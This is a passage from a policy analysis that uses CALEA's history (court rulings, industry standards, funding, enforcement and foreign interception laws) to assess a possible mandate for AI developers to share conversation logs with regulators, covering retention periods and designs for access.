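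Concerns about competition also led to wider coverage. Roy Neel, who spoke for the telephone companies at the 1994 hearing, wanted the bill to cover every telecommunications network. He argued that exempt networks would otherwise have lower costs, take his members' customers, and become "safe harbors for criminals". The FCC used much the same reasoning in 2005, when it wrote that covering all broadband providers would treat competitors alike and keep criminals from moving to less regulated platforms. Wherever the new boundary falls, companies already inside it have a reason to make the same argument.

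The FCC cited as further support many companies' statements that they were already giving the police similar help. If AI developers agree to share logs voluntarily, a regulator could later cite their cooperation as proof that a legal duty to do so would not be a great burden.

### The 2006 judgment

Universities, led by the American Council on Education, and other groups challenged the order. They had a strong precedent in a 2005 Supreme Court decision, which upheld the FCC's classification of cable broadband as purely an information service under the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That law defined "information service" in almost the same words as CALEA, but the FCC was now treating cable broadband as only partly an information service under CALEA.

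The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the FCC by two votes to one. In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*, Sentelle (2006) wrote for the majority that the 1996 law differs from CALEA in both text and purpose. The 1996 law lacks CALEA's replacement clause, and it excludes information services altogether, whereas CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide them. Congress passed the 1996 law to loosen regulation and CALEA to help the police. The FCC could therefore recognise a hybrid service, with a transmission part that CALEA covers and an information part that it does not.

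Judge Harry Edwards thought the FCC's reasoning was "utter gobbledygook". The Act defines information services as ones that customers receive "via telecommunications", so every exempt service has a transmission part. If the FCC could remove that part and regulate it, nothing left would meet the definition. Edwards compared this reasoning to treating cinemas as radio broadcasters because that would help control indecent material. He wrote that the agency should ask Congress for a new statute if it wanted more power.

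The disagreement was mainly about broadband. Edwards accepted that internet telephony replaces the local telephone and that the FCC could have used the clause to cover it. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, sided with Edwards on broadband. CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* reports Leahy's complaint that the court had stretched a law meant for the telephones of 1994 to cover "the Internet of 2006".

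Edwards's point about "via telecommunications" is hard to answer, but the majority did not have to show that the FCC's reading was better. It applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute even if they would have chosen another. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Earlier rulings that relied on it generally stand, so CALEA still covers broadband companies, but a court would now decide for itself what the Act means. The FCC would keep some advantage because Congress expressly gave it the job of deciding whether a service is a replacement. If it tried to extend the Act to AI receptionists, it could still expect a court to examine its reading more closely than in 2006.

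Even if the majority was right, the judgment suggests that chatbots and programming interfaces fall outside CALEA. Sentelle stressed that the exemption for information services still applied, and he quoted the FCC's assurance that broadband companies had no duties for email storage or web hosting. He also repeated the eight verbs that define information services to describe what stays outside the Act. The FCC extended coverage to the services that carry a message but not to the computing services that process it. Deployment logs come from that processing, so a mandate to open them to regulators would need a new law.

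Lawmakers drafting a similar law for AI would have to decide who can extend it to new services. CALEA's replacement clause gave the FCC a power that it left unused for a decade and then used to bring in a whole industry. An AI statute that named a few frontier developers, but let an agency add "similar" services when it thought the public interest required it, could grow in the same way. There is still a reasonable case for including such a power, because without the replacement clause a suspect could have escaped a built-in wiretap by switching from a telephone line to an internet calling service. Congress could limit the risk by requiring its own vote before any extension takes effect.

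### The failed attempts to cover online services

After 2006, the largest remaining gap in CALEA's coverage was the services people used over broadband, such as webmail, social networks and messaging apps. In 1994 Jerry Berman of EFF had told Congress that it did not need to cover online services, because their traffic travelled over carriers' lines, which the police could already tap. That argument weakened as more services encrypted their traffic, because a tap on the line then produced data that only the service or its users could read.

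In September 2010 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration was preparing a bill to require online communication services to be able to carry out wiretap orders. The administration never sent one to Congress. By 2013 the FBI planned instead to impose escalating fines, starting at tens of thousands of dollars, on companies that failed to comply with wiretap orders. Landau objected in *Susan Landau on USG Surevillance Via New Technologies* that the plan was another attempt to make modern technology behave like old-fashioned telephones.

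The technical objection was that many internet services have no equivalent of the telephone exchange. In May 2013, the Center for Democracy and Technology published *CALEA II* (Adida, Anderson and colleagues, 2013), a report by twenty computer scientists and engineers. It examined the risks of placing the tap in the software on people's own devices. An attacker could find the tap, and a criminal could replace the software with a version that lacked it.

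Weeks later Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, began to reveal how much data the NSA was collecting in bulk. Hurwitz argues that this upset a truce that had held since the 1990s. Companies had been free to offer strong encryption, but few people used it much, so the government could still get much of what it wanted. After Snowden, Apple and others encrypted more, and the companies the FBI needed had a commercial reason to distance themselves from the bureau. In October 2015 the administration decided not to seek legislation.

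The last serious attempt of the period followed the dispute over the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. In April 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein released a draft bill that would have required companies to hand over data in readable form when served with a court order. By then the FBI had opened the phone with outside help, so the most pressing example of the need for such a law was gone. Technology companies and security researchers heavily criticized the draft, and it never came to a vote.

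These defeats were largely about encryption, so they are weaker evidence about AI than they first appear. A messaging company can design its service so that it never sees its customers' words. An AI company ordinarily cannot, because the model has to work on readable text, so a mandate to open its logs would not usually require it to weaken encryption or tap anyone's device. The distrust that followed Snowden's disclosures is more relevant. People objected then to the government gathering records about everyone to find a few suspects. A live feed of all AI conversations would invite the same objection, and the conversations would reveal more than those records did.

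### Broader laws abroad

Britain has the kind of law the FBI failed to get. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build and maintain the means of carrying out warrants. An independent judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission. The Act applies to "telecommunications operators", but its definition of telecommunications services includes those that help people create, manage or store communications. It also counts signals between a person and a thing as communications, so it could plausibly cover a chatbot used in Britain.

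The notices are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any AI company has received one. The best-known case concerns stored files. Apple withdrew its strongest form of cloud encryption from British customers in February 2025, after press reports that it had received a notice covering encrypted backups. In August the American government said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new one limited to British users.

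As written, Canada's Bill C-2, introduced in June 2025, would have gone further than CALEA. It applied to "electronic service providers", and its definition of an electronic service included creating, storing and processing information in digital form. Similar activities exempt a company from CALEA, so the bill would have covered chatbots because of the same features that keep them outside the American law. Its heaviest duties were for "core providers", which the government would define later by regulation, and ministers could have issued orders to other companies. The bill met strong opposition on privacy grounds, and in October 2025 the government put many of its other measures into a separate bill without these provisions.

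Like CALEA, both countries' measures separate the capacity to hand over data from the authority to demand it. A British notice prepares a company to comply with a warrant, but officials still need the warrant before they can read anyone's messages. One part of the Canadian bill set out what providers would have to build, and a separate part would have given officials new powers to obtain information, including some demands that needed no warrant. An AI company could fall under either scheme without having to give a civil regulator ongoing access to its logs.

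## What telephone companies had to build, who paid and how the duty was enforced

CALEA gave telephone companies four years to make their networks tappable, but they took far longer. In 2006, more than seven years after the original deadline, the FBI estimated that only 10 to 20 percent of landline switches had the necessary software turned on. The figure comes from *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The delay was partly technical, but Congress had also let the industry write its own standards, excused old equipment unless the government paid to modify it, and allowed extensions. Anyone drafting a similar law for AI companies would face the same choices.

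### The four capabilities

Section 103 applies to equipment and services that let a customer start, receive or direct a communication. The carrier must be able to separate one subscriber's communications from everyone else's and let the government intercept them as they happen, or later if the government agrees to wait.

A carrier must also be able to supply call-identifying information, such as the number dialled, before, during or immediately after the call, in a form that lets agents match it to the call. This duty covers only information "reasonably available" to the carrier. Agents who want the numbers but not the conversation can use a pen register order, which a court issues once an officer certifies that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation. With only that order, agents may not get information that discloses the subscriber's location, beyond what the phone number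 itself reveals.

The carrier then has to deliver both kinds of material in a format that the government can send to a place away from the carrier's premises, over lines the government has obtained. In an emergency, the carrier may instead let agents listen on its premises if that is the only way to carry out the tap.

Finally, the carrier must do all this unobtrusively and with as little interference as possible to the customer's service. It must also protect the privacy of communications that the order does not cover and keep the tap secret. For mobile networks, the U.S. Code adds that when a tapped phone moves out of a carrier's reach and another company picks up its calls, the carrier must make available information that identifies that company.

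### One wiretap, from the order to the agency

When a judge authorises a wiretap on a mobile phone, the law enforcement agency sends the order to the carrier, where an employee has to activate the tap. Before carriers had CALEA software, people from both the carrier and the agency had to be at the switch during the surveillance, and the agency might wait several weeks for the data. With the software, the carrier's staff can set up a tap anywhere in the network from one central office, often within a day.

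The suspect now calls a supplier. Software in the network copies the call as it happens and sends the copy to the delivery function, which forwards it to the agency in two streams. A call content channel carries the voices, and a separate call data channel carries messages about the call, such as the number dialled, the time, and the antenna tower the phone was using. If the suspect puts the supplier on hold and brings in a third person, the data channel can carry a message about that too. The agency receives both streams at its collection function, usually a "wireroom" of computers that decode, record and play back the calls. These terms come from J-STD-025, the American telephone industry's standard for such taps. 3GPP, an international body that sets mobile phone standards, lists them alongside its own equivalents.

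The two channels let the carrier match what it delivers to what the judge allowed. With a full wiretap order the agency gets both, and with a pen register order it should get only the data. But some information is hard to assign to one channel. If the suspect calls a bank's automated line and types in an account number, the digits travel as tones in the voice stream, though a machine can turn them into data. Whether carriers had to make that conversion became the subject of a lawsuit.

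Section 103 does not specify what kind of line should connect the carrier to the agency. Some carriers used an ordinary phone line or an encrypted internet connection. Others insisted on a T-1 line, a dedicated high-capacity circuit that cost about $1,300 to install and could take two months to arrive. An official in California told the auditors that two landline carriers wanted a separate T-1 line to each of their switches in the agency's area, about 225 in all. The agency could not afford the roughly $292,500 this would have cost, so it kept using traditional taps, even though the carriers considered themselves compliant.

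### No dictated designs, and no duty to break encryption

The FBI promised in a 1997 statement that "Industry will control the technology, not law enforcement" (FBI). That promise largely follows from section 103(b) of CALEA, which gives no agency the power to require a particular design of equipment, service or network, or to prohibit a company from adopting one.

Carriers could use this protection to resist the FBI. In 2002 the telephone company SBC asked for more time to make its Siemens switches comply. The FBI apparently thought a solution was ready, because it had tested one with a small rural carrier. SBC replied that its own experts knew its network better, and that forcing it to install software they had rejected would amount to dictating the network's design. SBC may have been right about the software, which it said still had significant problems, but the clause makes it hard for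 outsiders to tell a real engineering objection from a convenient one.

Carriers could also launch a service before anyone knew how to tap it. Under section 107 (47 U.S.C. 1006), a company may deploy new technology even if no technical standard exists for intercepting it, but the lack of a standard does not excuse the company from the four capabilities. Some mobile companies introduced push-to-talk, which makes a phone work like a walkie-talkie, without a way to intercept it. The FBI later gave the auditors 57 examples of wiretap cases, of which 23 described failed taps, and 16 of those failures involved push-to-talk. Congress chose to accept some gaps in wiretapping rather than hold up new products by making carriers wait for a working tap.

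The encryption clause follows the same approach. A carrier does not have to decrypt messages it has no key for, so it can sell encryption where only the customers hold the keys, and no agency can use CALEA to forbid the product.

This clause would exempt very little today if Congress copied it into an AI law, because AI services normally work on readable text. It could matter much more if a developer learned to run a model on conversations that its own staff could not read. Customers with trade secrets or medical records would have good reasons to want such a service, but regulators would not be able to read the conversations either. CALEA's drafters accepted that outcome for telephones, but Congress might not accept it for AI. Congress should decide the question openly, because design neutrality would otherwise leave developers free to build such services.

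### The industry standard and the FBI's punch list

The four capabilities are too general for an engineer to build from, so section 107 provides a safe harbour. A carrier complies with section 103 if it follows a publicly available standard that an industry association or standards body has adopted for the purpose. The standard is optional, and the FCC rule that now governs telephone carriers also lets them comply through "another means of their own choosing". Any person or agency that thinks a standard is deficient can ask the FCC to set a better one.

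The Telecommunications Industry Association published the standard J-STD-025 in December 1997, after two years of proceedings and long negotiations with the FBI. Both sides of the surveillance debate promptly called it deficient. The Center for Democracy and Technology asked the FCC to remove two features. One reported which antenna tower a mobile phone was using, and the other covered packet data, which a network sends in small, separate pieces. The Justice Department and the FBI wanted nine more features, known as the punch list. In August 1999 the FCC kept both features the Center had challenged and granted six of the nine on the punch list, two of them only in part.

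Industry groups and civil-liberties organisations challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. They contested four punch-list items and the two original features.

| Punch-list item | What the agency would receive | FCC, 1999 | Court, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference-call content | The voices of everyone on a conference call the suspect set up | Granted in part | Not challenged |
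| Hold, join and drop messages | Who joined a conference call, went on hold or left | Granted | Struck down |
| Subject-initiated signals | The suspect's use of features such as call forwarding | Granted | Struck down |
| Network signals | Busy tones, message alerts and similar signals sent to the suspect's phone | Granted | Struck down |
| Timing information | Times that link call data to the conversation | Granted in part | Not challenged |
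| Dialled digit extraction | Every digit pressed after a call connects | Granted | Struck down |
| Surveillance status | Confirmation that the tap is working | Refused | Not challenged |
| Continuity check tone | A tone showing that the delivery line is live | Refused | Not challenged |
| Feature status | Notice of changes to the suspect's phone services | Refused | Not challenged |

In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, the court agreed that call-identifying information could include more than telephone numbers. But Tatel (2000) wrote for the court that the FCC had never explained how the statute's words covered the four items. The FCC had stretched "origin", one of the terms in the definition, to include the tone that announces a waiting call, and it described putting someone on hold and reconnecting them as a "temporary origin". This reading might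 have been defensible, but the FCC had not defended it. Tatel considered that failure especially serious because Congress had given the industry "the first crack" at writing the standard.

The FCC also had to meet section 103 by cost-effective methods and keep the cost to residential customers low. It relied on five software suppliers' forecast that they would earn $916 million from the original standard and $414 million from the punch list. The FCC acknowledged that this left out some of the carriers' costs, and other estimates for the original standard alone ran as high as $4 billion. It still approved each item, saying the cost was "not so exorbitant" as to rule it out. The punch list added more than 45 percent to the cost, and when the judges asked whether 90 percent would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer could only suppose that it was "a line-drawing exercise".

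Dialled digit extraction also raised a privacy problem. The FCC's order would have let agents with only a pen register order receive every digit, including bank account numbers and voicemail passwords. Commenters had suggested ways to give agents the phone numbers without the rest. The FCC rejected them because they would take police time and money, but Tatel pointed out that every privacy protection burdens the police to some extent. The FCC's lawyer told the judges that the agency had done "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying" about privacy, but the court wanted it to give reasons.

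The court upheld the two original features, tower locations and packet data. The government conceded that a pen register order alone did not entitle agents to tower locations, and the FCC had refused a request from the New York police for a more precise method of tracking phones. With packet data, carriers argued that they could not separate the address on each packet from its contents, so agents with a limited order would inevitably receive some of the conversation. The court replied that CALEA does not let anyone obtain content without the legal authority to do so. That is legally correct, but if a carrier cannot separate the two, agents would still receive content they have no authority to obtain. The tool calls in an AI log could pose the same problem.

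In April 2002 the FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002) gave fuller reasons and reinstated all four items, as the FBI wanted. The current rule also requires a control that can switch dialled digit extraction on or off. The litigation therefore changed fairly little of what carriers had to build, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that it was the main reason they finished so late. According to the telephone company Qwest, the punch list made up only 5 percent of the capabilities the police required.

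The FBI came to regard the arrangement as a mistake. Its officials complained that they had only one vote in groups the industry dominated, and that CALEA let telephone companies decide what the police needed. They would have preferred to make companies explain why a feature was not feasible. Carriers blamed the FBI for opposing any standard that lacked even one of its requests, when it could have started with the basics and added more later. Both complaints are plausible, but the punch-list case is a reason to keep some check on the FBI's requests, because the FCC had approved access to bank account numbers without explaining how it would protect them.

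### How many taps at once

A network that can carry out one wiretap may not be able to carry out fifty at once. Section 104 (47 U.S.C. 1003) therefore required the Attorney General to publish estimates of the actual capacity that carriers had to keep ready and the maximum capacity to which they had to be able to expand. The Attorney General gave this job to the FBI.

In 1995 the FBI first expressed the requirement as a percentage of each network's capacity. After objections it switched to fixed numbers for each area, based on a survey of wiretaps and pen registers between January 1993 and March 1995. The FBI's *Implementation of Section 104 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1998) set the final figures and gave carriers until March 2001 to meet them. It estimated the cost at about $87 million over three years. The estimate used a price of $460 per intercept from GTE,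 the only company to supply a figure.

The FBI counted 318 simultaneous surveillances in New York City's historical records and required carriers there to be ready for 401. In Greene County, in rural New York, it counted two and required carriers to be ready for three. Carriers objected that the FBI had counted any two surveillances on the same day as simultaneous, even if the suspects were never on the phone at the same time. In 2002 the appeals court upheld most of the FBI's capacity notice but asked the FBI to justify this counting method. The court also struck out a statement that five business days was a reasonable time for a carrier to expand towards its maximum capacity.

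The FBI answered that some carriers' equipment was tied up for an entire surveillance, whether or not anyone was talking. Because the FBI could not tell carriers which system to use, its capacity figures had to suit every system. It confirmed that answer in *Implementation of Section 104 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), more than five years after carriers were supposed to have the capacity in place.

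This was a slow way to produce a few numbers, but publishing them let anyone see roughly how much surveillance the government expected to carry out in a given county, a benefit the FBI probably did not intend. A court enforcing CALEA also cannot make a carrier meet demands beyond the capacity that the Attorney General has agreed to pay for. A live feed of every AI conversation would have no such limit unless Congress set one.

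### Who paid

Who pays for CALEA compliance depends on when the carrier installed the equipment. For equipment installed by 1 January 1995, section 109 (47 U.S.C. 1008) lets the Attorney General pay all the reasonable costs of modifying it. If the Attorney General does not agree to pay, the law treats the equipment as compliant until the carrier replaces it, significantly upgrades it or makes another major modification. Carriers normally pay to make newer equipment comply.

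A carrier can escape paying for newer equipment if the FCC finds that compliance is not "reasonably achievable". The FCC must ask whether compliance would cause the carrier or its users significant difficulty or expense, and it must consider eleven factors:

- the effect on public safety and national security
- the effect on rates for basic residential telephone service
- the privacy and security of communications the government has no authority to intercept
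- the need to use cost-effective methods
- the effect on the nature and cost of the equipment or service
- the effect on how it operates
- the policy of encouraging new technologies and services
- the carrier's financial resources
- the effect on competition
- how much of the design work began before 1995
- anything else the FCC considers appropriate

If the carrier wins, the Attorney General can pay the extra cost or excuse the carrier from complying. As of 2006, the FCC had never granted relief under this provision. The list sets out factors for the FCC to consider but doesn't weight them, so a carrier could not easily predict whether it would win. Section 107 gave carriers a simpler option, an extension of up to two years, and the FCC granted hundreds of these.

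Congress was slow to provide the money it had authorised. It made its first direct appropriation, of $60 million, in September 1996, and provided about four-fifths of the eventual total for fiscal years 2000 and 2001. By March 1998, seven months before the original deadline, carriers had not modified any equipment under CALEA and the FBI had not paid them anything.

The FBI decided it would be cheaper to buy software licences from a few switch manufacturers, including Nortel, Lucent, Motorola and Siemens, than to reimburse each carrier. Carriers then received the software free. The licences also covered switches installed after 1995, so public money subsidised equipment that the Act had generally left carriers to pay for.

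The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) gives the final accounts. Congress had put just under $500 million into the fund. The FBI spent $451.7 million on licences and $7.5 million on installing, activating and testing the software. Congress took back $40.3 million in 2007, which left $5,037. The auditors could not judge whether the licences were worth the price because the manufacturers would not disclose enough about their costs, though the FBI had negotiated large reductions from their opening offers.

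Carriers with a free licence still had to install and activate the software, and several waited for the government to pay for that too. One landline company told the auditors in 2006 that none of its 1,900 older switches complied, while all 300 of its newer ones did. Another had made one of its 290 older switches compliant. All eight carriers in the auditors' tables reported full compliance for their post-1995 equipment. These are the companies' own figures, but they are consistent with the statute, which gave carriers no reason to modify an old switch before the government paid.

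The sums varied widely. In September 2005 the FBI agreed to pay two carriers a total of $4.5 million to activate the software on 1,825 switches, or roughly $2,500 per switch. A third company asked for $170 million, and the FBI broke off the talks. Among companies that had to cover their own costs, one mobile carrier put them at about $14 million and another at about $40 million.

Police agencies also paid for each tap. A traditional wiretap cost about $250, while one with CALEA features cost about $2,200, even though the carrier did less work. One carrier charged an agency in Nevada $600 for a wiretap and an agency in California $2,600. The auditors could not tell whether companies were using these fees to recover the cost of building the CALEA features, because the bills were not itemised. Of 82 agencies that told the auditors they used electronic surveillance, 31 said that carriers' charges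 limited how many taps they carried out. The charges also gave police a reason to save wiretaps for cases that needed them.

### Missed deadlines and unused penalties

The original deadline was 25 October 1998. The FCC moved it to June 2000 because no available technology met even the industry's own standard. Many carriers then obtained further extensions to 2002, 2004 and 2006. The FBI complained about the delays, but from 2000 it supported a carrier's request for more time if the carrier supplied a schedule for upgrading its switches and did not delay upgrades in the areas that mattered most to the police. About 1,400 carriers sought extensions in the first round and about 400 in the round that opened in 2004.

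The FBI took the drop from 1,400 carriers to 400 as a sign that the other thousand now complied. The auditors did not accept this, partly because the 400 were not necessarily among the original 1,400. Nobody knew how many carriers there were. States license telephone companies, and the FCC told the auditors that state records were not always up to date. CALEA also did not require carriers to prove that they complied, so a company that rarely received wiretap orders could do nothing and hope that none arrived.

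Under section 108 (47 U.S.C. 1007), if a carrier fails to comply with CALEA, the court that issued a wiretap order can order it to comply, or the Attorney General can sue. Before ordering compliance, the court must find that the police had no reasonable alternative, such as another carrier's facilities, and that compliance was reasonably achievable with available technology, or would have been if the carrier had acted in time. The court must then give the carrier a reasonable time to comply, and it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 a day.

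By March 2006 the government had brought no enforcement cases. The FBI said it had no one to sue because the law treated older equipment as compliant and extensions covered the rest. An industry representative concluded instead that the Justice Department had never found a case in which it could prove both a carrier's failure and the loss of important evidence. Local police explained that they did not spend time and money getting an order for a tap if they already knew the carrier could not carry it out, and one official said it would take three months to get a hearing.

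The official's account explains why there were no lawsuits, but it does not rule out harm. The evidence of harm was thin, however. In 2004 the auditors reported that the FBI could not show how much the missing software had damaged surveillance, and none of the 57 cases the FBI supplied for the 2006 audit involved a problem with a landline. By then 88 percent of authorised wiretaps were on portable devices such as mobile phones and pagers. Carriers were slowest to upgrade landlines, where the police least needed it, so the low compliance figure for landlines overstates CALEA's failure.

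The Justice Department asked the FCC to enforce the Act instead. In 2006 the FCC adopted an order on how it would make carriers comply, including the broadband and internet telephone companies it had recently brought under the Act. It decided that it could act against carriers itself, without waiting for a court, and narrowed the grounds for extensions.

### What an AI law could copy

The conditions that section 107 attaches to the FCC's power over standards are probably the most useful part of CALEA for an AI law. When the FCC replaces an industry standard, it must use cost-effective methods, protect communications that the government may not intercept, and allow reasonable time for the change. Because Congress had written these conditions into the statute, the court could hold the FCC to them in 2000. Tatel objected that the FCC had failed to give reasons for the punch list. That objection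 does not depend on the *Chevron* doctrine, so it remains good law now that *Chevron* has been overruled. An AI regulator that wants a new category of log entry should have to explain what it would cost and whose conversations it would expose.

Congress could also follow CALEA in specifying what a company must be able to do without prescribing how. Developers build their logging systems differently and change them often, so a fixed design would soon be out of date. But the trouble with T-1 lines suggests that the law should at least specify the format and delivery method. It should also require companies to report whether they comply, which CALEA never did.

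The safe harbour is riskier. J-STD-025 came from an industry with many carriers and several equipment makers, and the FBI still felt outvoted. If three or four developers wrote the standard for AI logs, they would in effect be choosing how closely a regulator could watch them. A deadline after which the regulator could write its own standard would reduce that risk. CALEA sets the industry no deadline, and if the industry fails to produce a standard, the FCC can act only after someone petitions it.

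An exemption for existing equipment would achieve little in an AI logging mandate. Telephone switches stayed in use for many years, so the 1995 dividing line mattered for a long time. AI companies replace their models and rebuild the surrounding software far more often, so an exemption that ended with the next major modification might expire within months. This should make a logging mandate easier to introduce than CALEA was, because carriers complied far more readily when they could include the CALEA software in new equipment.

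### A few rich developers as payers

Congress paid to modify old switches partly because the duty fell on companies of very different sizes. The Census Bureau counted 3,497 telephone firms in 1992. Of the 2,321 that were not mobile or radio companies, all but 26 had fewer than 1,000 employees. A rural telephone company could hardly develop its own interception software, and it might never receive a wiretap order.

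Frontier developers are few, and much richer than most telephone companies were. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion in AI spending, and CALEA's entire $500 million fund would be 5 percent of that. These developers already log and screen their traffic for their own purposes, so a subsidy would be hard to justify. A regulator could also deal with each of them directly. The FBI told the auditors that it had made more progress with individual companies than in the standards groups.

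CALEA's penalty is also too small to serve as a model for companies this wealthy. A fine of $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million a year, which such a company could treat as a minor business expense. The newer bills in Congress set higher penalties, which start at $100,000 a day and reach $1 million or more.

Smaller developers would need different treatment if the duty ever reached them. A regulator could excuse a start-up using two of the eleven factors, a company's financial resources and the effect on competition. Small AI companies could also share an outside specialist instead of each building its own system. One internet telephone company paid a specialist about $100,000 to develop its interception system, plus at least $14,000 a month and $2,000 for each tap. However, this arrangement would give another business access to users' conversations.

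Making developers pay for everything would remove one restraint on the government. Under CALEA, the FBI had to find money to modify an old switch, and police departments had to decide whether a wiretap was worth $2,200. A regulator with a free feed would have little reason to ask for less data. Congress could restore some of that restraint by making the regulator pay from its own budget for each category of data it requests, even though developers could easily afford the cost.

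## What a live feed of AI logs would contain and how it could be built

An AI company could build a live feed far more easily than telephone companies built their wiretap systems, because it already has its users' conversations as readable text. Making sense of the feed would be much harder. If one ChatGPT message in a million were dangerous, a detector that wrongly flagged only one harmless message in a thousand would still raise about a thousand false alarms for every real one. A regulator could ask for less, such as flagged conversations or statistics, but would then depend on the company's own tools to determine what it saw.

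### How an AI service differs from a telephone network

A telephone company carries conversations between other people, but an AI company takes part in the conversation, since its model writes the replies. Under CALEA, engineers had to copy a call from a switch while people were still talking. An AI company would mainly need a program that sends each new log entry to a second address.

A regulator could ask for only the model's replies, on the ground that it supervises the company and the replies are the company's product. This would give users limited protection, because a reply can reveal what the user wrote. For example, a reply to someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together will almost certainly name both.

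AI companies often search their traffic already. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the classifiers Anthropic uses to detect and block harmful conversations, and the small group of staff who may read conversations that appear to break its rules. A live feed would let the government do this kind of monitoring too, and the government has much more power over users than a company that can close their accounts.

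Long sessions by AI agents have no close telephone equivalent. An agent may spend hours searching the web, reading email, running programs and calling on other AI systems. The volume of agent use can quickly exceed that of ordinary chat. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that agents working through its Codex product now produce 99.8 percent of the company's internal weekly output tokens, the small pieces of text that models write.

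The log of an agent's session can include the words of people who have never used the service, such as those who wrote the emails the agent read. It also records the requests the agent sent to another company's software and the responses it received, but not what that software did to produce them.

The harm may also lie in a pattern that is visible only across many entries. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to generate keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the company's rules, and investigators found the abuse only because many accounts were asking for the same thing.

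### What the logs leave out

Developers normally have no logs from open-weight models, which people download and run themselves. If a business runs such a model on rented computers, a regulator might turn to the cloud company, but that company may not be able to read the data either. Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025) explains that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed-off part of the hardware. With Microsoft's and Amazon's versions, the company's own staff cannot see what the customer is processing. Customers can also keep the encryption keys for their stored files.

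The same could eventually happen to services that developers run themselves. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that some companies are working on homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. If they succeeded, officials would have to get the conversation from the user's device.

A mandate that covered only existing logs would also miss business customers with zero data retention agreements, under which OpenAI never logs what they send or what the model returns. The text must still exist in readable form while the model is processing it, so a law could in principle require the company to copy it then, but this would override the agreement.

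AI developers' internal use of their own models may matter most for safety. According to Kwon and Casper, AI companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, designed to comply with any request. Some internal systems can also change experimental code or launch training runs. Outside customers reach a model through an interface that meters and logs their requests, while employees may be able to rewrite the system's standing instructions. A logging law would have to mention internal use explicitly to cover any of this.

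These gaps also affect whose logs would remain in the feed. De Mello Barreto points out that malicious users can move to another model after a ban, or spread their work over several models to avoid detection. Someone planning a serious crime would have good reason to leave a service they knew the government was watching, while most people asking about medicines or homework would probably stay.

### How long companies keep logs

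A feed copies each entry as the service creates it, so unlike every alternative that relies on stored logs, it does not depend on how long the company keeps its records. OpenAI describes its retention periods on several policy pages, including *How chat retention works in ChatGPT*, *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that Anthropic was extending its retention period to five years for users who do not opt out of having their chats used for training.

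| Type of use | How long the company normally keeps the text |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
| ChatGPT, files added to a project | Until someone deletes the file or project, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days |
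| OpenAI's programming interface | 30 days in the company's logs |
| The same interface with zero data retention | Not at all |
| Claude, consumer accounts without the opt-out | Five years |

OpenAI makes exceptions for legal and security reasons, and in 2025 one of those exceptions temporarily became the general practice. The *New York Times* and other news organisations, which were suing the company for copyright infringement, complained in January that it was deleting chats that might be evidence. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order the "wholesale preservation" they wanted and asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. The company objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and cited privacy laws around the world that give people a right to deletion.

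By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would take such steps without a court order. On 13 May, the judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion. She wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

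The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use of the API. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or customers with zero data retention, whose data was not stored. OpenAI appealed the order, kept the saved text separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team access it.

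The dispute over future chats ended in a settlement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI, as of 26 September, from the general duty to preserve them. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to dozens of listed website domains.

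This episode suggests what a regulator could require without a feed. OpenAI set up separate data tables for the chats, so a company can evidently keep records it would normally destroy without handing them to anyone. But for more than four months, OpenAI kept conversations that people had deleted, despite having promised to erase them. The settlement then replaced a duty covering nearly every consumer with one covering identified accounts, which is much closer to how CALEA works.

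### Five designs for access

A regulator could receive AI logs in at least five ways, which differ in how much data leaves the company and whether the regulator could receive it live.

| Design | What the regulator gets | Could it be live? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw stream | Every logged prompt, reply and tool call | Yes |
| Query interface | Answers to the questions it submits | Yes, if a question runs continuously |
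| Terminal on company premises | A view of the logs, but no copy | Only while someone is watching |
| Feed of flagged events | Conversations that a classifier marks as dangerous | Yes |
| Aggregate statistics | Topics, counts and trends | Not usually |

### A raw stream

When the service writes its log entry about the two medicines, a program makes a copy, encrypts it and sends it to the regulator. The regulator decrypts, stores and indexes the entry, and uses its own software to score the text for danger. Officials could see the question, the answer, the search of the drug database and, unless the company removed them, the user's account details.

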